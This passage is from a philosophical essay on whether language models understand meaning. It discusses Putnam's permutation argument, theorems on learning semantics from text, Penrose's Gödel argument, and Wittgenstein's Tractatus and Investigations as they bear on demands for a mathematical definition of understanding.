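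van Duijn and colleagues describe two replies that don't depend on how much a model has read. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argue that the meaning of a concept lies largely in its relations to other concepts. People don't learn "prime number" or "quark" by perceiving one, and text contains many of the relevant relations. Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen argue that speakers can refer to things they have never encountered. We can talk about the mathematician Peano because we belong to a community whose use of the name goes back to him, and a model trained on that community's writing may inherit the reference. But this second reply makes reference depend on a model's past as well as its function, as in the case of the AI therapist and Alex.

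### Two cats and a dog

There is some evidence that text-only models learn the structure of things they have never perceived. In a 2021 study that van Duijn and colleagues cite, the arrangement of colour words inside such models resembled the arrangement of colours in human perception. But Hilary Putnam's permutation argument, from *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), suggests that even a perfect match wouldn't determine what the words refer to.

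Suppose the world contains only two cats, Tibbles and Felix, and a dog, Rex. We can reinterpret the language by changing what each name refers to and which animals "is a cat" applies to, so that the same sentences stay true.

| | Usual interpretation | Permuted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Tibbles" refers to | Tibbles | Felix |
| "Felix" refers to | Felix | Rex |
| "Rex" refers to | Rex | Tibbles |
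| "is a cat" applies to | Tibbles and Felix | Felix and Rex |

"Tibbles is a cat" is still true, because "Tibbles" now refers to Felix, and "is a cat" still applies to Felix. "Rex is a cat" is still false, because "Rex" now refers to Tibbles, and "is a cat" no longer applies to Tibbles. "There are exactly two cats" is also still true.

The trick works for any number of things. If π is the permutation, a name that referred to a now refers to π(a), and a predicate that applied to a now applies to π(a). A simple sentence therefore has the same truth value as before, and so does any sentence built from simple ones with "not", "and" or "every". Putnam did the same for every possible situation, so that each sentence is true in exactly the same circumstances as before. We therefore could not work out what a language's words refer to from a list of all its true sentences.

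The obvious reply is that "cat" refers to cats because cats, not dogs, cause us to use it. Putnam answered that this only adds another sentence to the list, and that we can reinterpret "cause" too. Critics such as David Lewis thought this missed the point, because causation itself would fix the reference, not a sentence about causation. Lewis also suggested that words tend to refer to natural groups of things, which would rule out a predicate that applies to one cat and one dog. This restriction is like allowing only linear alignment maps, and it needs a similar justification.

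Putnam's argument applies to people's sentences as much as to a model's. If our words do refer to definite things, something other than the sentences we accept must determine which things they refer to. Whether a model could have it too is a separate question.

### A theorem about learning from text

In *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) give part of the worry about grounding a mathematical form. They set reference aside and ask whether a system could work out from text which expressions have the same value.

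They write ⟦e | κ⟧ for the value of expression e in context κ, the text on either side of it. The system can consult an assertion oracle, which tells it whether two expressions have the same value in a given context:

ℵ(e, e′ | κ) = 1 if ⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧, and 0 otherwise.

The idea comes from computer code, where programmers often write checks such as "assert x == 3". They usually expect these checks to pass, so a system that reads enough code could learn which expressions are equal. The oracle gives a system more help than real code would, because it correctly answers any question about whether two expressions are equal.

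A class of languages is emulatable if there are two programs, μ and δ, that work for every language in the class. The first, μ, can consult the oracle, and turns each expression into a representation. The second, δ, can't consult it, and compares two representations in a given context. For all expressions that are valid in that context,

⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ if and only if δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) is true.

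This definition depends only on whether values are the same, so a system that consistently swapped one value for another would meet it. Putnam's permutation therefore does not prevent a system from meeting the definition.

The positive result is about strongly transparent languages, in which an expression has the same value wherever it is valid. Arithmetic with whole numbers and plus signs is an example. Given "2+6", μ goes through all possible strings in a fixed order, uses the oracle to check whether each one equals "2+6", and returns the position of the first that does. Since "5+3" also has the value 8, μ returns the same position for it, and δ only has to check that the positions match. The search always ends because μ eventually reaches the expression itself.

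The negative result uses short Python programs in which an expression's value depends on its context. Each program defines a function, leq(), that checks whether n < M. The program then prints either leq() or True. It specifies n but not M, which could be any whole number or infinity.

Suppose μ compares leq() with True for n = 3, 50 and 1,000, and finds them equal each time. It would find the same whether M were infinite or 1,001, so it produces the same representations in both cases. But when n is 1,001, leq() is true if M is infinite and false if M is 1,001. δ gives the same answer in both cases, so it must be wrong in one of them. More comparisons don't help, because there is always a larger value of M that fits them all.

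The proof depends on a strict definition, under which the system has to be right for every n, however large, after a finite number of questions. If n were always below a million, about 20 well-chosen comparisons would be enough. A person who could only ask the oracle would fail in the same way as a machine, so the theorem shows a limit on what any learner can work out from this kind of evidence. It doesn't show that machines in particular lack understanding. Merrill and colleagues say their proof doesn't cover natural languages, although they expect a similar result there.

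### What later work changed

Experiments with real models fit the theorem fairly well. Wu, Merrill and colleagues (2022), in *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning*, trained models on artificial languages. The models learned relations of meaning when the language was strongly transparent but did worse when values depended on context, though this doesn't show that they are unable to learn those relations in the second case.

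Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022), in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, prove a more optimistic result with different assumptions. They replace the oracle with the exact probabilities of texts, and sameness of value with entailment, where one sentence entails another if the second is true whenever the first is. In their simplest case, speakers pick sentences at random from those they believe to be true. Someone who has just said "John has at least two cats" is then as likely to add "John has at least one cat" as to repeat the first sentence, because both are true whenever the first is. They are less likely to add "John has at least three cats", because that is only sometimes true. So x entails y exactly when

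p(xy) = p(xx),

where p(xy) is the probability that a text begins with x followed by y.

Real people avoid stating the obvious, so the main theorem assumes speakers who try to be informative and brief. For them, x entails y exactly when

p(xy)/p(x$) = p(yy)/p(y$),

where $ marks the end of the text. Roughly, y is as redundant after x as it would be after itself. Estimating these probabilities by counting sentences would take an enormous amount of text, about 10¹⁰ sentences for four-word sentences and 10¹⁷ for ten-word ones. The second figure is about ten million times the training data of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. A language model might do better, because it can estimate the probability of sentences it has never seen.

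Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried this on real models, including Meta's Llama 2. On several large datasets, the models' probabilities distinguished entailed sentences from others better than chance, but mostly in the wrong direction, with entailed sentences more likely than the theory predicted. One reason may be that people repeat themselves more than the theory assumes. In samples of news, reviews, books and other writing, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences were entailed by the five before them, whereas speakers who avoided redundancy would produce fewer than 0.005%.

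The 2021 theorem therefore doesn't show that text contains too little information to learn about meaning. But the later results are about entailment, which is a relation between sentences. Putnam's permutation leaves every entailment unchanged, so someone who thinks understanding requires reference can accept all these results.

### Penrose and Gödel

Roger Penrose's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) is about mathematical understanding, and it starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. A formal system is a set of axioms and rules whose consequences a computer could list. Let F be a formal system strong enough for ordinary arithmetic. Gödel showed how to construct a sentence G that is true exactly when F cannot prove it. If F is consistent, meaning that it never proves a contradiction, then it can't prove G, so G is true.

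Penrose argues that human mathematical understanding is not computable. If a human mathematician's ability to recognise mathematical truths were equivalent to some formal system F, he says, the mathematician could see that F is consistent and therefore that its Gödel sentence G is true. F can't prove G, so the mathematician could do something that F can't. The same argument applies to any F.

The standard reply, which Putnam gave to an early version of the argument in 1960, is that we may not be able to see that F is consistent. Gödel's reasoning shows only that if F is consistent, then G is true, and F can prove this conditional too. The F that matched a person's abilities might be too complicated for anyone to check, and it might be inconsistent. The logician Gottlob Frege was confident in the axioms he published in 1893, until Bertrand Russell found a contradiction in them in 1902. David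 Chalmers argued in 1995 that assuming we can know we are free of error leads to a contradiction, whether or not our minds are computable. I find these replies convincing, as most logicians seem to.

Searle allows that a program could answer every question as well as a person does and still not understand. Penrose, by contrast, thinks that no program could match what people can do in mathematics. If he is right, a program's lack of understanding would show up in its behaviour.

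### Whether understanding has to feel like something

Harnad says meaning and understanding have two sides. One is what a system can do, and he thinks GPT-4 can do an astounding amount. The other is that it "feels like something" to understand that the cat is on the mat, and he says GPT-4 lacks this feeling.

If understanding requires experience, a formal test could miss it. Suppose two systems computed the same function with the same parameters and the same internal steps, but only one of them felt anything. Then only that one would understand. Functionalists deny that this is possible. But even if they are right, and some formal property always accompanies experience, we would still have to find out which one. Harnad accepts that even his test for robots couldn't detect feeling, and that we have no idea why a grounded robot would need feeling in addition to its abilities.

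Understanding may not require experience. A mathematician in dreamless sleep still understands calculus, so understanding doesn't require a feeling at the time. People can also feel that they understand something when they don't. In experiments by Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil in 2002, people thought they understood how everyday devices such as zips work, then lowered their ratings after trying to explain them. Neither example rules out the view that only a being capable of experience can understand anything, but that view needs a separate argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people who reject Searle's link between consciousness and meaning can hold that a program understands without being conscious.

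### Where people stand now

Søgaard finds five views of language models in the literature and adds a sixth. The views differ on whether models grasp relations among words (for example, that buying a car means buying a vehicle) and on whether the models' words refer to anything.

| View | Relations among words | Reference to things |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax only | No | No |
| Inference only | Yes | No |
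| Matching structure | Yes | Yes, because their internal structure resembles that of the world |
| Inherited reference | Yes | Yes, because they learned from people whose words refer |
| Chatbots only | Yes | Only for models that learn from human feedback |
| Søgaard's own view | Yes | Yes, through both structure and inheritance |

He places Searle, Bender and Koller in the first group, but suspects that they really hold the second view, because models are too small to have memorised all their inferences. His main evidence for matching structure is that researchers have built bilingual dictionaries by lining up the internal representations of words in two languages, without any translated examples. In reply to Newman's objection, he says that the distances between these representations are fixed, so an arbitrary matching won't work. But lining up two sets of representations does not by itself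 connect either of them to the world, and he calls the result "weak" reference.

Søgaard also argues that inheritance alone is too easy a test of understanding. A model that had learned only that capital letters often follow full stops would pass, because it had learned from human writing. He argues against the view that only chatbots refer by imagining a model already so good at dialogue that training it as a chatbot changes nothing. On that view, the chatbot would understand and the original wouldn't, although they were identical. He finds this absurd, but many philosophers accept something similar about people. In another of Putnam's thought experiments, two physically identical people mean different things by "water" because the liquid in their lakes and rivers is different.

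The computer scientist Christopher Manning argues that models, like people, learn meanings from connections between words. Someone who has never come across a shehnai, a wind instrument, can learn something about the word by being told that it is like a traditional Indian oboe. Durt replies in *The Meaning of Context and Co-text for Human Understanding* that this description helps us only because we already understand "Indian" and "oboe", partly through our experience of the world, whereas a model has only relations between pieces of text. This is a good reply if understanding a word takes more than knowing its relations to other words, but Piantadosi and Hill deny that it does.

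In *What Does It Mean to Understand Language?*, Casto, Fedorenko and colleagues (2026) propose that deep understanding requires the brain's core language areas to pass information to other areas, which model people, objects and places. The core language areas respond as strongly to "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" as to a sensible sentence about walking a dog. Casto and colleagues take this as evidence that these areas produce only a shallow understanding. Their clearest example of a system with only shallow understanding is GPT-2, a model from 2019, so it tells us little about newer systems. The proposal is also still a hypothesis even about people.

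van Duijn and colleagues conclude that current models are neither mere parrots nor full understanders, and that the philosophical dispute is partly about words. They also point out that newer systems can act as well as read. A system that deletes a file and then can't open it gets some feedback from the world about what "delete" means, though mostly as more text. As far as they know, nobody has tested whether acting in this way changes how a model represents what its words mean.

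## Wittgenstein's Tractatus and the call for silence

None of these arguments against formal definitions implies that we should stop discussing whether models understand. People who think we should, at least until there is a mathematical definition, often borrow the last sentence of Wittgenstein's *Tractatus Logico-Philosophicus* (1922). Wittgenstein finished this short book in 1918, and it first appeared in German in 1921. It consists of numbered remarks, in which 4.12 comments on 4.1, 4.121 on 4.12, and so on. The last remark, number 7, is a single sentence with no comments. The scope of the silence it calls for depends on the theory of language in the earlier remarks, much of which Wittgenstein later rejected.

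### Pictures, and what they can't picture

In 1914 Wittgenstein noted that a court in Paris had used toys to show how a road accident happened. Suppose a toy van is behind a toy bus. Each toy stands for a real vehicle, and their arrangement represents the van as being behind the bus. Nobody can tell whether this is right by examining only the toys.

Wittgenstein thinks sentences work in the same way. "The van was behind the bus" combines words that stand for things, and so pictures a possible fact. This explains how we can understand a new sentence if we know its words, and how a sentence can be false and still mean something.

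A picture must have something in common with what it pictures. The toys can represent where the vehicles were because toys have positions too. A musical score looks nothing like a symphony, but the two share a structure, and a musician who knows the rule can work out either one from the other. Wittgenstein calls the minimum that any picture must share with reality "logical form", which is roughly the ways things can combine.

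He argues that a picture can't picture this shared form. We could add a third toy to stand for the match between the toys and the vehicles, but it would be just another toy, and we would have to explain how it represented anything. Sentences have the same problem, because any sentence about what sentences share with the world would already have to share it. To describe logical form, we would have to get outside logic (4.12).

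But we can see logical form in the sentences we use. "Rex barks" and "Rex is old" show that they are about the same animal by using the same name, but neither states this. Wittgenstein therefore distinguishes what a sentence says about how things are from what it shows. He concludes that "what can be shown cannot be said" (4.1212).

Wittgenstein also puts ethics outside what can be said. He thinks the world contains only facts, none of which is worth more than any other, so there can be no ethical propositions (6.42). "The driver was drunk" pictures a possible fact, but "The driver did wrong" is meant to add a judgment of value, which no fact could match. He treats the existence of the world similarly. We can say how things are in the world, but wonder that there is a world at all belongs to what he calls the mystical, which is inexpressible and "shows itself" (6.522).

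### Two translations of the last sentence

In German, remark 7 is "Wovon man nicht sprechen kann, darüber muss man schweigen." The 1922 translation by Frank Ramsey and C. K. Ogden reads "Whereof one cannot speak, thereof one must be silent." David Pears and Brian McGuinness later translated it as "What we cannot speak about we must pass over in silence."

The older version is closer to the German. "Pass over" suggests that there is something to pass over, as when a biographer leaves out a scandal. The translations of 6.522 differ in a similar way. Ramsey and Ogden translate "Unaussprechliches" as "the inexpressible", while Pears and McGuinness translate it as "things that cannot be put into words". Someone who reads only the later translation may find it easier to believe that Wittgenstein had a collection of unsayable truths in mind.

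The translations agree on "cannot", the most important word for the argument about models. A concept that lacks a definition today might get one next year, but on Wittgenstein's view logical form can never be stated. The silence he calls for is permanent, so it is an odd precedent for people who want us to be quiet only until we have a definition.

### Whether a missing definition requires silence

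The argument for silence about models seems to be this:

1. Whatever can be said at all can be said clearly.
2. Nobody can say clearly that a model understands something until "understands" has a mathematical definition.
3. So nobody can say it yet.
4. Where we cannot speak, we must be silent.

The first and last steps come from Wittgenstein. The second doesn't, and it conflicts with several things he wrote.

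In the Tractatus, Wittgenstein holds that the propositions of everyday language are "logically completely in order" just as they are (5.5563). People can express any thought without knowing how each word gets its meaning, much as they can speak without knowing how they produce each sound (4.002). He thinks this order is hard to see because the surface of language disguises it, but that analysing a sentence would uncover a definite sense it already had.

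Bertrand Russell gave a different impression in his introduction to the book, writing that ordinary language is always more or less vague and that Wittgenstein was concerned with the conditions for a logically perfect language. Ramsey doubted this account of Wittgenstein's aim in a 1923 review, because Wittgenstein seemed to mean most of his claims to apply to ordinary language too. The demand for a mathematical definition fits Russell's account better than it fits the book.

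We also can't define every word before using it, because a definition explains one sign by means of others. Wittgenstein thinks the simplest signs can't be defined at all (3.26). People learn them from sentences that use them. Unlike "bus", "understands" may need a definition because people disagree about it, but that reason has nothing to do with the limits of language.

Wittgenstein himself explains what it means to understand a proposition. It is "to know what is the case, if it is true" (4.024). Someone who understands "The van was behind the bus" knows how the vehicles must have been placed for it to be true, even if they don't know whether it is. The remark is only about sentences, not subjects such as arithmetic, and it relies on "know", which is about as hard to define as "understand". Wittgenstein also says near the end of the book that his own propositions are senseless, which presumably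 includes this one. Still, he would hardly have written it if he thought nobody could use "understand" without a mathematical definition.

Wittgenstein's remarks on mathematics are a bigger problem for the proposal. He holds that mathematical propositions "express no thoughts" (6.21). We use them only to get from one non-mathematical statement to another, as when we infer from 12 boxes of 12 eggs that there are 144 eggs. A mathematical definition of understanding could be useful in the same way, by taking us from measurements of a model to a conclusion about whether it understands. But the mathematics would not itself be a statement about the model. So if we accept Wittgenstein's view of what can be said, we can't also hold other statements to the standard of mathematics.

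Uncertainty is not a reason for silence either. Wittgenstein calls tomorrow's sunrise a hypothesis because we don't know that it will happen (6.36311), but he doesn't treat it as unsayable. If "this model understands long division" has a sense, people can assert it tentatively, argue about it and turn out to be wrong.

The best support for silence in the Tractatus is its remark that "Socrates is identical" has no meaning because nobody has given "identical" a meaning as an adjective (5.4733), even though the sentence looks like "Socrates is wise". "The model understands" might be similar. We know how to use "understands" of people, and may have assumed too quickly that the word still means something when we apply it to a program.

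This is a better argument than the one about definitions, but it doesn't require mathematics either. Wittgenstein's method, in 6.53, is to show people who say something metaphysical that they have given no meaning to some of their words. We would have to do this case by case. If someone says that a model understands long division, we can ask what they mean. They might answer that it divides numbers that weren't in its training data, explains its steps correctly and detects wrong steps. That answer gives the sentence a meaning in plain English, and we can then ask whether the sentence is true.

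### What we could say about a model

Wittgenstein counts the propositions of natural science as sayable, and he includes psychology among the natural sciences (4.1121). So most of what researchers report about models should be sayable too, though some other claims are less straightforward.

| Claim | Can we say it, by the standards of the *Tractatus*? |
|---|---|
| "The model adds 95% of these pairs correctly." | Yes. It could have been false, and we can check. |
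| "Replacing this internal value changes the answer from 6 to 12." | Yes, for the same reason. |
| "The model believes that Paris is in France." | Probably, if something in the model represents Paris as being in France. |
| "These internal states have the same structure as addition." | Doubtful. Sameness of structure is something that shows itself. |
| "The model has every ability and internal process that understanding takes, but it doesn't really understand." | Not until the speaker explains what "really" adds. |
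| "We ought to respect anything that understands." | No, because it is about value. |

The claim about structure matters because Freeborn's definition of understanding depends on such claims. Which internal states a network has is an ordinary fact, since training could have produced others. But if two given structures match, they could not have failed to match. Wittgenstein calls such a match an internal relation, and thinks that propositions can show it but not assert it (4.122). If he is right, we can report what the network does but can't state the definition.

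Wittgenstein's account of belief is more helpful to people who want to talk about models. He says that "Anna believes that the van was behind the bus" really has the form "'p' says p" (5.542), although it seems to describe a relation between Anna and a proposition. One fact, an arrangement of elements in Anna's thinking, represents another, the arrangement of the vehicles, because the elements of the first stand for those of the second. This account does not require a soul that does the believing.

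In his introduction, Russell explains that the first fact could be a set of words, a mental image, the beginnings of a bodily movement or countless other things. Logic concerns only what these have in common. This analysis does not seem to exclude the internal state of a computer. When researchers say that the Othello model represents a particular square as occupied, they seem to be making a claim of the form Wittgenstein describes.

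It is much harder to say what makes an element stand for one thing and not another. Putnam's permutation argument raises the same problem about the words "cat" and "dog", and the *Tractatus* doesn't offer much of an answer. Wittgenstein does write that we connect a sentence with a possible situation by thinking its sense (3.11). A sceptic could use this to argue that a model's sentences are pictures only because people read them that way. So the analysis suggests that we can meaningfully ascribe beliefs to a model, but not that such ascriptions are true.

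Cora Diamond argues in *The New Wittgenstein* (edited by Crary and Read, 2000) that, on Wittgenstein's view, we can report what someone thinks only by using a sentence that we understand ourselves. If we can't make sense of "God is three persons", we can report that Smith uttered those words, but not that he said that God is three persons. To say that a model believes Paris is in France, then, we have to understand "Paris is in France", but we don't first need a theory of how the model works.

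Diamond adds that Wittgenstein would treat an account of someone's mental associations, and the natural laws governing them, as a change of subject. This is close to Strawson's complaint about explication. We might likewise learn a lot about how a network produces its sentences from an exact description of its mechanism, without learning what, if anything, it thinks.

### Russell, Ramsey and Neurath

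The book's obvious problem is that Wittgenstein spends most of it describing what he says nobody can describe. He admits this in 6.54, writing that whoever understands him will finally recognise his propositions as senseless. The reader has to climb up through them and then "throw away the ladder".

In his introduction to the Tractatus, Russell observed that Wittgenstein "manages to say a good deal about what cannot be said", and admitted to "a certain sense of intellectual discomfort". He suggested that, although no language can describe its own structure, a second language might describe the structure of the first, a third might describe the second, and so on without end. We could then use another language to state anything that Wittgenstein thinks a language can only show.

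Russell expected Wittgenstein to reply that the theory would still apply to all these languages taken together. Russell answered that there might be no such totality. He called this idea very difficult and said he could see objections to it that he didn't know how to meet.

Logicians have since done much of what he suggested. In the 1930s Alfred Tarski showed how to define truth for a formal language in a richer one, and logicians now routinely describe one language in another. This is good evidence that we can state at least some of what Wittgenstein thought we could only show. His defenders can still reply that the richest language in use always has a form that nobody has described.

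Russell suggested that if we can't say something in one language, we can try to build another in which we can. This is probably the most helpful suggestion for people who want a mathematical definition of understanding. But it doesn't support silence in the meantime, because English is already rich enough to describe formal languages, and logicians regularly use it to do so.

Ramsey argued that if philosophy is nonsense, we should take that seriously and not pretend, as Wittgenstein does, that it is "important nonsense". He added that what we can't say, we can't whistle either. He compared a philosopher in this position to a child who is told to say "breakfast" and replies that he can't. Asked what he can't say, the child answers that he can't say "breakfast".

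Anyone who claims that a model's understanding is unsayable faces a similar problem. They must have some idea of what we can't say about the model, or they couldn't tell that it is forbidden. If they can explain that idea, the topic isn't unsayable, and if they can't, it is unclear what they want us to be silent about.

Otto Neurath, a member of the Vienna Circle of scientifically minded philosophers, objected that the last sentence of the *Tractatus* is worded as though there is something of which we cannot speak. He thought that people who want to avoid metaphysics should be silent, but not *about* anything. He wanted scientists to restrict themselves to statements about things and processes in space and time. He could have accepted "the model understands" as shorthand for some observable pattern of behaviour, while rejecting the idea of a further, hidden understanding.

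### Whether there is anything to be silent about

Scholars still disagree about whether Wittgenstein believed in unsayable truths. Elizabeth Anscombe thought he did. On her reading, as Diamond describes it, some nonsensical sentences, such as "There is a distinction between objects and facts", are attempts to say something that would be true if it could be said. Others, such as attempts to deny that distinction, have only confusion behind them. Anscombe was aware of how strange this is, and Oskari Kuusela quotes her remark about the "comical frequency" with which people explaining the Tractatus want to say things and then add that they cannot be said.

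Peter Hacker also defends this kind of reading. In his contribution to Crary and Read's collection, he sorts the apparent unsayable truths of the *Tractatus* into ten groups, including the harmony between thought and reality, the meanings of symbols, the logical relations between propositions, and ethics. So much of the book is hard to dismiss as something Wittgenstein didn't mean, especially since he writes in 6.522 that there is the inexpressible.

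Diamond and James Conant defend the resolute reading, which, according to Bronzo (2012), Diamond first outlined in a 1988 essay. In *On Reading the Tractatus Resolutely*, Conant and Diamond deny that the *Tractatus* contains ineffable truths and that Wittgenstein recognises two logically different kinds of nonsense, one ordinary and one more sophisticated. Diamond argues that all nonsense is simply nonsense, so a metaphysician's favourite word has no more meaning than "piggly wiggle".

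On this reading, the sentences of the *Tractatus* seem to make sense while we climb the ladder, and we finish the book when we see that they don't. Diamond points out that in 6.54 Wittgenstein asks us to understand *him*, not his propositions. To understand him, we have to imagine taking nonsense for sense, so that we can feel its attraction and then give it up.

Hacker thinks the resolute reading is inconsistent because its defenders have to rely on some of Wittgenstein's remarks, such as the one about "Socrates is identical", to argue that his remarks are nonsense. Maurer notes in *Is the Resolute Reading Really Inconsistent?* that resolute readers make the same charge against their opponents, who treat sentences as nonsense while learning truths from them. Both charges seem fair. Remark 6.522 is hard to reconcile with the resolute reading and 6.54 with Hacker's, so the text alone may not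 settle which reading is right.

We can judge the call for silence about models without settling whether Hacker is right. Suppose he is, and that a model's understanding is one of the things that can only be shown. We might then see it in what the model does, but no definition, mathematical or otherwise, could state what it is. The same would presumably be true of people's understanding.

If Diamond and Conant are right instead, there is no hidden fact about the model that we must stay silent about. People who have given "understands" a meaning are free to speak. If they haven't, they have made no claim for us to forbid, and the useful response is to help them see this. Neither reading supports staying silent until someone supplies a definition and then speaking.

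### Silence as a working rule

Someone could defend silence as a good habit without relying on Wittgenstein. Suppose Ben denies that a model understands arithmetic. When the model solves thousands of new problems, he says it has memorised similar ones. When researchers show that it hasn't, he says it is using shortcuts. When they find a general method for addition inside it and show that the model uses this method, he says this is only a mechanism. If Ben admits that no discovery about the model could change his mind, it's hard to see what anyone could learn about the model from his claim.

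People who believe in machine understanding can do the same thing by counting every success as understanding and every failure as carelessness. A company selling a model may find this convenient, because "it understands your business" sounds like a promise but is very hard to disprove. A rule against unfalsifiable claims would stop both sides from doing this. In many cases people would lose little by following it, since they could report what the model does instead. "It found 48 of the 50 errors in these contracts" is more useful to a lawyer than "It understands contracts."

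This rule owes more to the Vienna Circle than to the *Tractatus*. Carnap held for a time that a statement outside logic has meaning only if someone can specify what evidence would count for or against it, a principle Edward Witherspoon describes in an essay in the same collection. A well-known objection to this principle as a theory of meaning is that it isn't clear what evidence would count for or against the principle itself. The objection doesn't apply to a working rule, which only has to be useful.

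Ben could satisfy the rule without a mathematical definition by saying in advance, in ordinary English, which results would change his mind. If we also required a mathematical definition, a teacher could not say that a pupil doesn't understand fractions, and a surgeon could not ask whether a patient has understood the risks of an operation, because we have no mathematical definition of human understanding either. We could exempt people from the rule, but then we would have to explain why an undefined word is good enough for them and not for models.

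Silence would also make a definition harder to find. People judge proposed definitions by comparing them with cases they already feel fairly sure about, such as the program that zips a novel. If we had to wait for a definition before saying that this program doesn't understand the novel, we would have no way to tell a good definition from a bad one. Physicists would have had the same problem if they had refused to call anything hot until they had defined temperature.

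Even the milder rule, which bars only claims that nothing could count against, would stop Harnad from saying that GPT-4 lacks the feeling of understanding, since he accepts that no test could detect it. It would also stop anyone from saying that GPT-4 has it. This is a drawback, though some people will be glad to lose a question they consider idle. If there is a fact about whether a machine feels anything, it could matter a great deal, and our inability to test for it now doesn't show that there is nothing to find out.

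## Whether the word needs a single definition

By the time he wrote *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Wittgenstein had given up much of the *Tractatus*, including the theory behind its call for silence. He argues in the later book that a word can work perfectly well without a definition, and he examines the word "understand" at length. He also lists some of the things people do with language, such as giving orders, telling jokes, guessing riddles and praying, and asks readers to compare this variety with what logicians, including his younger self, have said about language (23).

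Wittgenstein's simplest example is a builder and an assistant whose whole language is "block", "pillar", "slab" and "beam". When the builder calls "Slab!", the assistant brings a slab. Wittgenstein suggests that someone who acts on the call in this way understands it (6). He calls a practice like this, including the words and the actions, a language-game.

### "Now I can go on"

In another language-game, a teacher writes the start of a number series and a pupil has to continue it (143). Suppose the series is 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. If the pupil writes digits in random order, the lesson cannot continue. If he writes 1, 0, 3, 2, 5, 4, we may want to say that he has understood, but wrongly. Wittgenstein adds that there is no sharp line between random and systematic mistakes, so anyone who hopes to recognise understanding by the pattern of a system's errors will also face borderline cases.

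Later, A writes 1, 5, 11, 19, 29 while B looks for the rule, until B exclaims "Now I can go on!" (151). B seems to have understood the series in an instant, so we might expect to be able to say what happened in that instant. But it could have been any of several things:

- B thought of the formula n² + n − 1 when A reached 19, and then saw that it also gives 29 for n = 5.
- B noticed that the differences are 4, 6, 8 and 10, which makes the next number 41.
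- B found the series familiar and simply continued it, perhaps with a feeling that it was easy.

The understanding can't just be the formula coming to mind, because a formula could occur to someone who had no idea how to use it. It can't be the feeling either, because B could have the feeling and then get stuck.

Writing the right numbers is a better candidate, but Wittgenstein says that nobody can state how many B would have to write (145). A pupil who is right up to the hundredth number may go wrong at the next one. Saul Kripke later developed a related worry into an argument about rules. Knowing a formula for the series doesn't guarantee the right numbers either, because people can apply a formula in more than one way. This counts against the view that understanding is a state that produces the right answers, since Wittgenstein thinks people who say this are imagining something like deriving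 the series from a formula. How someone applies the formula "is still a criterion of understanding" (146).

On a common reading, a criterion in this sense is evidence that is part of the meaning of "understand", so it doesn't fit neatly into the distinction between what understanding consists in and what is only evidence of it. Someone who watched a pupil continue dozens of series correctly, and couldn't see what this had to do with understanding, wouldn't know what the word means. Criteria can still mislead us, for example if the pupil has the answers written on his sleeve. If this reading is right, a good test of understanding can be part of the word's meaning without defining it.

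Wittgenstein also advises us not to think of understanding as a mental process (154). We can ask whether someone's toothache lasted all day, but it is odd to ask whether they have understood a word continuously since yesterday, or whether they know how to play chess all the time or only while making a move. He thinks "understands" is closer to "can", and links it with mastery of a technique (150), which is also how he describes understanding a language (199). When a woman is eating dinner, we still say that she can drive, and we don't look for any driving going on inside her. The circumstances in which an inner event occurs, rather than the event by itself, justify B in saying "Now I can go on" (155). These might include B's having learned algebra.

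Wittgenstein asks why something found in every case of understanding should *be* the understanding (153). This is a fair challenge to definitions by internal structure, because researchers would first have to use behaviour to pick out the systems that understand. Such definitions are still possible, though. People could recognise gold long before anyone knew about the protons that now define it. Wittgenstein also notes that something scientists observe alongside a phenomenon today may define it tomorrow (79). On his view, they would then be changing the definition rather than discovering what the word had always meant.

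### The reading machines

Wittgenstein tries out these ideas on a simpler word, "read". He uses it for saying printed words aloud and for similar activities, such as writing from dictation, and he doesn't count understanding the words as part of it (156). He imagines people training humans or other creatures as reading machines (157). An untrained pupil looks at a word and makes a sound that happens to be about right. An onlooker says the pupil is reading, but the teacher says it was an accident. The pupil then gets more and more words right, until the teacher says "Now he can read!"

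Wittgenstein says that it makes no sense to ask which word the pupil really read first unless we supply a definition. We might say that it was the first word in the first run of 50 correct ones. If the pupil got word 212 wrong and the next 50 right, he began to read at word 213. If we had chosen a run of 20, he might have begun at word 150. The teacher didn't need either definition to see that the pupil had learned to read.

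Asking which word was read first would make sense for a machine that turned marks into sounds as a pianola turns holes in a paper roll into music. We could say that it began reading when certain parts were connected with wires. For the living pupil, "reading" meant responding to written signs in certain ways, whatever the mechanism.

Someone might object that we know too little about the brain, and that if we knew more, we could see when the connection for reading formed (158). Wittgenstein answers that we assume such a connection must exist because we find that kind of explanation convincing, not because anyone has observed it.

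We train neural networks on examples, like the pupil, but we can also inspect every connection, as with the pianola. Even so, we can't tell exactly when the network that learned to add modulo 113 began to add by looking inside it. In a similar network, Neel Nanda and colleagues found that the method based on rotations grew stronger gradually, starting well before the network could add pairs it hadn't trained on. Anyone who wants an exact starting point has to choose one, such as the first training step after which the network gets 99% of new pairs right. So at least in this case, Wittgenstein's conclusion holds even though we know the mechanism, as he did not for brains.

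### Games and boundaries

Wittgenstein asks what all games have in common, and tells us to look instead of assuming that there must be something (66). Many games involve competition or have winners and losers, but someone playing patience has no opponent, and a child throwing a ball at a wall can't win or lose. He finds a network of overlapping similarities, like those of build, eye colour and walk among members of a family, and calls them "family resemblances" (67). He compares the concept to a thread, whose strength comes from many overlapping fibres and not from one that runs its whole length.

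We could try to save the definition by saying that a game is anything with at least one feature from a list long enough to cover every game. Wittgenstein dismisses this as playing with words, like saying that something runs through a whole thread, namely the overlapping of its fibres.

We seem to apply the word "understands" by different criteria in different cases. People understand jokes, proofs, timetables and each other's grief. Laughing at the right moment is a good sign that someone has understood a joke, but not a timetable. Someone who can't explain a joke may still understand it, but we would doubt that a student who couldn't explain any step of a proof understood the proof.

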